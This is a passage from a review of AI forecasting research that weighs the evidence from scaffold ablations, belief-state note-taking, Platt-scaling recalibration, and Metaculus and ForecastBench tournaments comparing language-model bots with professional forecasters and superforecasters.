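Every change made the score worse, but only by 0.004 to 0.006, and the table has no confidence intervals. Even if two versions' forecasts typically differed by only 5 percentage points on events with a 30% chance, the difference between their scores over 37 events would have a standard error of about 0.0075, so any one of these results could easily be luck. The fact that all four changes made the score worse adds little evidence, because each is compared with the same result for the full scaffold. If the full scaffold happened to do well on these 37 events, the other four versions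 would all look worse.

The base probability has better support. On 369 Polymarket questions about whether a price or other value would pass a threshold, GPT-5.4's base probabilities scored 0.0980 on their own, and the factors improved that to 0.0938. Chronos-2 and TimesFM, two AI models built to forecast time series, did worse on the same questions, at about 0.124, although Cao and colleagues gave them a year of past values for each question. The factors improved accuracy on every platform and with every model, but on these questions most of the accuracy came from the base probabilities.

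Those 369 questions were about two thirds of the Polymarket set, so the main result depends heavily on questions that suit a price formula. On questions about whether a share price would land in a given range, GPT-5.4 used the same family of formulas 92% of the time. Its forecasts differed mainly in the method used to estimate how much the price usually moves, and forecasts using each of the three common methods beat the market price.

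Much of the Polymarket gain may therefore come from getting the model to use a standard financial formula consistently. That is useful, but it doesn't show that the scaffold would help with most of the questions in the human tournaments, such as whether a government will fall. The Kalshi results are some evidence that it can help outside finance, since GPT-5.4's score on entertainment questions improved from 0.128 to 0.094. In one of those forecasts, the model made a useful non-financial calculation, estimating a singer's weekly streams from her daily count on Spotify.

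The scaffold helped less on sports questions. On Polymarket, it improved GPT-5.4's score on them only from 0.2538 to 0.2517, and both scores are worse than saying 50% every time. Sports gains were larger with the other models and on Kalshi, between 0.008 and 0.026, so the scaffold can still help on these questions.

The question counts also overstate the evidence. On 22 April 2026, news of a ceasefire with Iran lifted the whole stock market, so a model that took it into account would have done better on many questions about shares at once. Those questions are closer to one test of the ceasefire forecast than to dozens of separate ones. GPT-5.4 included the ceasefire as a factor in only about half of its forecasts for that day, although the ceasefire often appeared in its search notes.

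Cao and colleagues could find that lapse because the scaffold records each factor. They had a language model compare the factors in stock forecasts with what happened afterwards. It judged that 73% of the factors pointed in the right direction, that 66% had about the right strength, and that GPT-5.4 exaggerated factors far more often than it understated them. The agent had included 74% of the important factors it could have known about. A developer could use such results to shrink the multipliers, but Cao and colleagues have not yet added that correction.

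### The Bayesian Linguistic Forecaster

A looser structure has the model keep notes under fixed headings and revise them as it works. *Agentic Forecasting using Sequential Bayesian Updating of Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) introduces a system of this kind, the Bayesian Linguistic Forecaster. After each search or other action, the model must update a "belief state" and explain any change. The belief state contains a probability, a confidence level, the main evidence on each side and the open questions. A run lasts up to ten steps, and the system combines five runs.

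One run forecast whether the website WorldAtlas would show the name "Gulf of America" before July 2025. The model began at 50% and dropped to 5% after a search suggested that attempts to rename places usually fail. It jumped to 65% after finding President Trump's executive order and the change on Google Maps, and stayed there through several fruitless searches. Then it found that WorldAtlas used fixed map images, which can take years to update, and finished at 28%. The other four runs missed the detail about the images. The site did not make the change in time.

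The model does no formal Bayesian calculation, despite the system's name. Murphy describes the belief state as working notes that shape how the model updates, with no rule fixing the size of each change. The system therefore structures the evidence but lets the model judge the probability, while AuditForecast structures both.

Murphy tested the system on 400 ForecastBench questions from two rounds in October and November 2025, mostly with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Half came from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and half asked whether a figure such as a temperature or share price would be higher on certain later dates. Some questions appeared in both rounds, so there were 355 distinct ones.

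The events had already happened by the time of the test, so the system had to filter out later news. In an audit of one round, a second model flagged only 1.5% of the search results that got through the filter, but at least one flagged result reached the forecaster on 14 of the 76 questions for which it searched the web. The scores may therefore be slightly too good.

| Forecaster | Market questions | Data questions | Average |
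|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian Linguistic Forecaster | 0.026 | 0.139 | 0.083 |
| Cassi, a leading rival system | 0.032 | 0.163 | 0.098 |
| Market prices and base rates, with no language model | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.104 |

The last row is a demanding comparison, because it needs almost no computation. It uses the market price where there is one and otherwise the past frequency for that type of question, such as 23% for any increase in recorded conflict events. The first version of the paper, from April 2026, reported that Murphy's system reliably beat the market prices. In a later revision, the system's advantage is clear only on the data questions and could be due to chance on market questions.

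Part of the data advantage comes from taking decisions away from the language model. The model struggled with seasonal temperatures, so a simple statistical method based on similar past patterns makes those forecasts alone. For share prices, no system beat chance. The value of a procedure can also depend on how the question is worded. ForecastBench questions are about whether a share will be higher than it is today, and a price formula gives a probability little more than 50%. Polymarket questions are often about a price some distance from today's, where the same formula is informative.

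### Removing parts of the system

The April version reports what happened when Murphy removed each part of the system. Its main measure was the distance between forecast and outcome, which rewards exaggeration. A forecaster who believes an event is 70% likely would expect 58 points out of 100 for reporting 70% and 70 points for reporting 100%. The table uses the paper's other measure, a logarithmic score that rewards honest probabilities. It gives 100 for certainty in the right answer and 0 for a 50% forecast.

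| Version of the system | Score |
|---|---|
| Full system, high reasoning effort | 54.1 |
| Medium reasoning effort | 55.7 |
| No specialised data tools | 52.8 |
| One run instead of five | 50.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, a smaller model | 49.2 |
| No web search | 45.6 |
| No belief state | 43.3 |
| All searches at once, then one round of reasoning | 39.2 |

Removing the belief state reduced accuracy at least as much as removing web search, and far more than running the system once instead of five times. Reducing reasoning effort from high to medium made no reliable difference. On these figures, Gemini 3.1 Pro gained much more from keeping organised notes than from thinking longer. Searching step by step also helped a lot, because a model that sends all its queries at once can't follow up on what it finds.

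The revised version qualifies the result about the belief state, which helped Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash but not GPT-5.4 in more closely matched comparisons. GPT-5.4 may already keep track of its evidence well enough without separate notes. If so, the belief state compensates for a weakness that some models no longer have, and developers would need to test it again whenever they change models.

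Murphy also tried explicit Bayesian updating on 80 questions. The best version scored 65.73, compared with 70.38 for the ordinary system, on a Brier-based index where higher is better. These scores correspond to Brier scores of about 0.117 and 0.088 respectively, so following the formal rule made the model considerably less accurate.

This agrees with the failure of the Bayesian prompt in 2024 but seems to contradict AuditForecast, which also multiplies odds. The timing of the updates may explain the difference. AuditForecast starts from a calculated probability and, in its published examples, merges overlapping multipliers and then applies one to three. An agent that updates formally throughout its research may encounter the same news several times and count it each time. It also needs a sensible number for every piece of evidence, and GPT-5.4 tended to exaggerate even the few numbers it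 chose under AuditForecast.

Another possibility is that multiplying odds contributes little in either system. AuditForecast beat weighing evidence in prose by only 0.005 on 37 events, and most of its accuracy on threshold questions came from the base probability. The evidence for calculating a good starting probability is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular way of updating it.

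### Recalibration

The usual way to recalibrate AI forecasts is Platt scaling, which raises the odds to a power and multiplies them by a constant:

new odds = *c* × (old odds)^*a*

A developer chooses *a* and *c* to fit past forecasts whose outcomes are known. Setting *a* above 1 moves forecasts away from 50%, which corrects excessive caution, and setting it below 1 moves them towards 50%, which corrects overconfidence. Changing *c* shifts every forecast up or down. With *a* at √3 (about 1.73) and *c* at 1, a 70% forecast becomes 81% and a 90% forecast becomes 98%.

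The correction can worsen forecasts as much as it improves them. If events forecast at 70% happen 81% of the time, raising the forecast to 81% improves the expected Brier score by about 0.013, but if they happen 70% of the time, the same change worsens it by the same amount.

Both results occur in practice. *AIA Forecaster* reports that Platt scaling on the average of several forecasts gave its system the lowest Brier score of the methods it compared. The system's forecasts had been too close to 50%, and the largest gains came from those between 20% and 40% or between 60% and 80%. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* applied a fixed power of √3 to averaged forecasts from GPT-5.1 with web search, which worsened the Brier score from 0.1517 to 0.1542. Forecasts of an event and of its opposite also became less consistent with each other.

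Other models are overconfident and need the opposite correction. *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026) describes a calibrator trained on question outcomes and on human forecasts of the same questions. It improved Claude Sonnet 4's Brier score by 14%, from 0.146 to 0.125, and did better than Platt scaling. Some of that gain goes beyond recalibration, because the calibrator also improved how well the forecasts separated events that happened from events that did not. Platt scaling with a positive power can't improve that separation, because it keeps the forecasts in the same order.

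The largest gains come when the original forecasts are very badly calibrated. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) fitted Platt scaling separately to each model in each scientific field. This correction cut the Brier scores of four general-purpose models by 0.077 to 0.102, but those of three models already trained for the task by only 0.001 to 0.007. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.200 after the correction, so it scored at least 0.277 before, worse than the 0.25 from always forecasting 50%. The best of the models trained for the task was still ahead at 0.171.

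That experiment measured the most that recalibration could achieve, because it used known outcomes from the same fields, which a developer who starts forecasting on a new subject doesn't have. A single correction may also not suit every subject. Murphy found Gemini 3.1 Pro overconfident on Polymarket questions and underconfident on economic and weather data, so using the same power for both would improve one group and harm the other. Murphy's system therefore adds a separate shift for each source of questions.

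Even so, the revised version of Murphy's paper shows no clear gain from recalibrating Gemini 3.1 Pro, although the test should have favoured one. Murphy fitted the correction for each forecast on all the others, which could include forecasts of the same question for different dates. A developer can avoid that problem by fitting the correction on older questions and checking it on newer ones, though the fit may no longer hold once a new model replaces the one that made the forecasts.

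## What live AI forecasting tournaments show

Many experiments on AI forecasters use past events, so the outcome may be in a model's training data or turn up in a search. Live tournaments avoid that problem because the events haven't happened yet. They also test scaffolds that dozens of developers built independently. But the bots differ in model, scaffold, budget and how carefully they were built, so it is hard to tell why the winners did better. The Good Judgment Project raises a similar difficulty, because its volunteers differed in both ability and enthusiasm.

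### How FutureEval works

The forecasting site Metaculus runs the main live AI forecasting contest. According to Metaculus' *FutureEval*, it consists of a leaderboard of major models that all get the same prompt, tournaments for bots, and human forecasters for comparison. The main bot tournament runs every four months and has a $50,000 prize pool.

*Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) analyses the spring 2026 season, in which 173 bots, 111 of them from outside developers, answered 297 scored questions. Just over half were yes/no questions. The others asked for a number, such as Tesla's deliveries in the first quarter, or a choice between several options.

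FutureEval opened a new question every two hours and gave bots 90 minutes to answer it. Only a bot's last forecast before the question closed counted. Bots therefore couldn't gain by returning to a question weeks later, although revising forecasts had the strongest link with accuracy among the human volunteers. Effort in FutureEval means reasoning, searching and repeated runs within one short session.

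Metaculus chose ten professional forecasters for their track records and clear explanations, and they answered 99 of the same questions as the bots. They had three days for each question and could read and discuss each other's forecasts, which the bots could not see.

Metaculus compares the two sides by combining the ten professionals' forecasts into one and the forecasts of ten strong bots into another. For yes/no questions, it takes the median. It picks the bots by their results on the questions the professionals did not answer, so a bot can't get into the team through good luck on the shared questions. The bot team's score on a question is

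100 × ln(bot team's probability / professionals' probability)

where both probabilities are for the outcome that occurred. Suppose the bots give an event 60% and the professionals give it 75%. The bots score −22 if it happens and 47 if it doesn't. The peer scores that rank individual bots work the same way, but they compare a forecast with the average of everyone else's, so a bot of average accuracy scores about 0.

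### Bots against professional forecasters

Metaculus has made this comparison in six seasons, and *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports the latest results. A negative score means the professionals did better.

| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
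| Second quarter 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −7 to 6 |

The summer interval is a rough calculation from the reported p-value of 0.935.

In the second quarter of 2025, the bot team typically gave the actual outcome a probability about 18% lower than the professionals did, such as 57% when the professionals gave 70%. By spring 2026 the gap was about 1%. That improvement is about four times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be luck. The further change in summer could easily be chance.

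In spring, the professionals did better on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. The bots scored −2.51 on yes/no questions and −5.02 on the nine multiple-choice questions, but 3.47 on questions with numerical answers. A year earlier, they had clearly trailed the professionals on all three types.

Individual bots lagged further behind the professionals than the bot team did. Nine of the ten professionals outscored every bot in spring, and four did so in summer, when professionals took six of the top ten places. Combining forecasts may help bots more than professionals, because the professionals had already read each other's reasoning and their forecasts had probably moved closer together before they were combined.

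Combining bots' forecasts helps only while the added bots are good. In spring, the best single bot scored −4.51 against the professionals, and teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. Teams of four did best, but the differences between these sizes are too small to recommend one. Scores fell as teams grew beyond ten and levelled off at around 50 bots. In summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, far worse than the top ten.

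A median gives every bot equal weight, so weak bots can outweigh strong ones. If ten strong bots forecast 85% and twenty weaker ones forecast 65%, the median is 65%, the same as it would be without the strong bots. The human crowd in IARPA's later tournament similarly did better when the researchers gave stronger forecasters more weight.

### Bots against superforecasters

ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters. In early 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* reported that superforecasters led by 0.017 Brier points, or about a year of AI progress. It projected that AI systems would match them in November 2026, with an interval from January 2026 to November 2027.

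The gap likely closed sooner. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. In tests of equal accuracy, the p-value was 0.41 for a system from the company Cassi and between 0.14 and 0.16 for entries from xAI and Google DeepMind. These results don't rule out equal accuracy, but they don't prove it.

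Superforecasters last answered ForecastBench questions in July 2024, so the Forecasting Research Institute compares them with current models on different questions by adjusting each score for question difficulty. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the AI systems keep improving while the human baseline stays the same. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a financial interest in the result, but the institute also warns that its own extrapolation becomes less reliable with time. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. FutureEval doesn't have this problem, because professionals and bots answer the same questions in the same week, and it also finds that they perform almost equally well.

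*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) describes a different weakness in ForecastBench's market questions. The benchmark shows forecasters the market price from ten days before their forecast is due. On an index where 100 is perfect and always saying 50% scores 50, submitting that price unchanged would have scored 70.9. Three quarters of the 273 leaderboard entries did no better.

Cassi's system scored 76.6 and the superforecasters 75.6. The superforecasters' score is based on only 57 resolved market questions, so the one-point lead is weak evidence that Cassi's system forecasts better. After correcting for the number of tests, Dominus found that no entry reliably beat the market price on the day forecasts were due.

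The same analysis found that ForecastBench's own simple baseline models scored 51.5 without the market price and 68.1 with it. They gained far more from the price than from their own reasoning, and lost some of that gain when they moved their forecasts away from the price. In the AuditForecast experiments too, a good starting probability accounted for most of the accuracy on questions about prices.

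In the Metaculus Cup, bots compete with the site's human users. On 20 August 2026, bots held five of the top ten places, according to *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026), whose author works with Preseen, a company that makes AI forecasters. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) concludes that AI now equals or beats the best people on ordinary forecasting questions. These contests provide good evidence that AI equals the best people, but still only weak evidence that it is better. Alexander also thinks it is still unclear how well this success carries over to less ordinary questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash.

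### One prompt, different models and settings

Metaculus also enters its own bots, 65 of them in spring 2026, and these are the closest thing FutureEval has to a controlled experiment. Each bot searches for news, usually through the AskNews service, and passes the results to a language model with a prompt of about 30 lines. The bot then combines five forecasts into one.

The model is prompted to consider the time left, what will happen if nothing changes, and one scenario that would lead to each answer, and to keep in mind that the world usually changes slowly. Some of the bots use other search services, but most differ only in the model and its reasoning setting.

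This design separates thinking from searching better than FutureSim did, because the news search comes before the model starts to reason, so a higher reasoning setting can't lead to more searches. The table gives average peer scores among the in-house bots, with 95% intervals.

| Model | Standard setting | Higher reasoning setting |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 4.56 (1.33 to 7.79) | 11.32 (7.18 to 15.45) |
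| GPT-5.2 | 6.47 (3.68 to 9.26) | 8.62 (5.12 to 12.11) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6.20 (2.88 to 9.52) | 8.94 (6.35 to 11.53) |

The intervals overlap in every row, so no single pair is conclusive. But Metaculus ran eight such pairs, and the higher setting won all eight. If the setting made no difference, the chance of that would be about 1 in 256. However, all the bots answered the same questions, so a few questions that happened to favor longer reasoning could have helped several bots at once.

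Results were less consistent in an earlier season, the second quarter of 2025, when o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did better with more reasoning but o3 did worse. More reasoning seems to help most models, as it did in the controlled tests, but how much is hard to predict. GPT-5.1 gained 6.8 points in spring and its successor, GPT-5.2, gained 2.2, though luck may explain much of that difference.

Effort mattered about as much as the choice among good models. The twelve best in-house bots scored between 5.89 and 11.32, and GPT-5.1 gained slightly more than the width of that range from its higher effort setting. Newer models weren't always better. OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, scored 8.46, almost the same as GPT-5.2 at its higher effort setting.

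The choice of search service mattered less. In spring, eleven in-house bots used the model DeepSeek-R1 with different ways of searching, including no research at all. The bot using Perplexity's search did best, averaging 3.47, followed by the one using AskNews at 3.23. The interval for AskNews overlapped those of all but three of the other bots. Differences between search services are too small for a single season to detect, though controlled tests find large benefits from news.

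Optimising the prompt also gave disappointing results in live use. Metaculus used a program to search for a better GPT-4.1 prompt by comparing the model's forecasts with those of the Metaculus community. In fall 2025, the bot with the resulting prompt averaged a score of 2.76 on about 350 live questions, below the 4.71 averaged by the bot with the ordinary prompt.

### What outside builders added

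In the four seasons from the third quarter of 2024 to the second quarter of 2025, the best in-house bot finished 4th, 6th, 1st and 2nd, so a simple prompt on a strong model was enough to beat nearly everyone. In fall 2025, the best in-house bot with the standard prompt came 14th, and a version that could run its own searches came 10th. In spring 2026, the best in-house bot came 18th, the first time none had reached the top ten.

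Wilson attributes this to better scaffolds. The winning bot, GreeneiBot2, runs several kinds of research in parallel, takes screenshots of the web pages that will decide a question, and combines several forecasts. The top ten bots averaged between 13.2 and 18.9 points, with intervals about 8.5 points wide, so their order is mostly luck.

But the winners had newer models as well as better scaffolds. Outside developers could switch models during the season, while Metaculus kept its own bots unchanged. Nine of the ten best outside bots in the survey used GPT-5.4, and the best in-house bot used GPT-5.1. The best simple bot placed 14th in fall and 18th in spring, but the field grew from 134 to 173, so both results were just inside the top 11%.

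Metaculus estimates that in fall 2025 a good scaffold improved a bot's forecasts about as much as nine months of progress in the underlying models. The top five bots with scaffolds beat a simple baseline by 5 to 11 points per question, and frontier models were improving by about 0.9 points a month, so the range is roughly 6 to 12 months. Alexander similarly puts general-purpose models about six months behind specialised forecasting systems.

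Estimates based on the winners are probably too high, because winners are partly lucky. If fall scores were as noisy as spring ones, the top five of 50 equally good bots would finish about 3 to 5 points above the average by chance. Luck could explain much of a 5-point lead but not much of an 11-point one. A fairer test would run a winning scaffold and the simple prompt on the same model in the next season.

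### What the makers of the best bots report

After each season, Metaculus asks bot makers how their bots work and compares the answers with the bots' results. The spring 2026 analysis covers 33 features of the 42 bots that answered at least 100 scored questions. The table sets some of its correlations beside the findings from fall 2025, when 39 makers replied. A positive correlation means that bots with the feature tended to do better.

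| Feature | Fall 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 as the final model | – | 0.42 |
| Checking similar questions or markets | 34% of winners, no non-winners | 0.34 |
| Web scraping | – | 0.33 |
| Development hours | 0.08 | 0.32 |
| Model calls per question | Winners 28, others 7 | 0.20 |
| Number of research sources | 0.42 | 0.19 |
| Cost per question | Top 15 winners $1.40, bottom half of winners $0.50 | 0.17 |
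| Explicit base rates | 0.38 among winners | 0.02 |
| Capping forecasts at a maximum and minimum | 0.48 among winners | −0.03 |
| Combining several forecasts | – | −0.19 |
| Pushing forecasts away from 50% | – | −0.30 |

In the fall survey, 34 of the 39 respondents already used a frontier model, and Metaculus concluded that the remaining differences came largely from scaffolding, meaning what makers built around the model. The spring results don't confirm the details. Capping had the strongest link with scores among fall's winners but no link in spring. The link with explicit base rates also disappeared, while development hours showed the opposite pattern.

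No spring result was statistically significant after Metaculus corrected for the number of features. Testing 33 features at the usual 5% level should produce one or two false positives, and four features met that threshold before the correction. If none of the features mattered and they were unrelated to one another, the strongest correlation would still typically be about 0.36, only slightly below GPT-5.4's 0.42. The strongest correlation in any season is also the most likely to be inflated by luck, so it should usually shrink in the next one, as capping's did.

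Real effects are also easy to miss in small samples. With 42 bots, a feature whose true correlation with accuracy is 0.2 has only about a one in four chance of being significant at the 5% level, even before any correction. Detecting it reliably would take nearly 200 bots, more than entered. The correlations of 0.20 for model calls and 0.17 for cost are therefore compatible with a useful benefit from effort or with none.

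The survey can make a useful method look harmful. Combining several forecasts correlates negatively with performance, although controlled tests show that averaging usually improves accuracy a little. The negative correlation could be chance, or people with weaker models may have relied more on averaging.

Some distortions come from who answered the survey. Winners had to fill it in to collect their prizes, so they made up 62% of the spring respondents but only 28% of all participating owners. Studying winners alone, as some of the fall analysis did, can create or hide links between features. If either good research or careful capping were enough to win, for example, every winner that didn't cap would have good research. Capping could then look useless among winners even though it helps.

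The makers' descriptions of their own bots show that a "yes" to using base rates could mean a library of past frequencies that limits how far the model can move its forecast, or one sentence in a prompt. One maker called such a library the single biggest improvement to their bot. Another finished 20th in the fall tournament with a simple bot, then added a more complex way of combining forecasts, extra research queries and several corrections, and dropped to about 63rd. These reports are useful for choosing what to test, but they can't isolate the effect of any one change because each maker changed several things at once.

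The human tournament studies share some of these weaknesses, since researchers didn't assign the volunteers' habits either. A developer who spends hundreds of hours on a bot, like a volunteer who spends thirty hours a week on forecasts, may succeed because they care more or know more. A larger budget can also buy a better model, more model calls and more testing, which makes it hard to credit any one of them.

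But the studies of human forecasters provide considerably stronger evidence. Mellers and colleagues had 743 forecasters, which puts the margin of error on a correlation at about 0.07, compared with about 0.3 for 42 bots. The website recorded how often people revised, whereas bot makers answered from memory after they knew how their bots had ranked. The link between revising and accuracy also held when Atanasov and colleagues measured the two on different questions, and no feature of the bots has passed a comparable test.

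Metaculus can test some features without relying on the makers' answers. Anyone with the original forecasts can apply a cap on extreme forecasts to every bot and recalculate the scores. Under Metaculus's scoring, lowering a forecast from 5% to 1% gains 4 points if the event doesn't happen and loses 161 if it does, so it raises the expected score only when the true chance is below about 2.5%. A cap at 5% would therefore help bots that are often wrong at the extremes and lower the others' scores only slightly.

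Metaculus has already measured the effect of recalibration by applying Platt scaling to bots' forecasts from the first half of 2025. This improved their Brier scores by 0.016 on yes/no questions and 0.005 on multiple-choice questions. In spring 2026, bots that pushed their forecasts away from 50% tended to do worse, so a correction that suits one season's bots may not suit the next season's.
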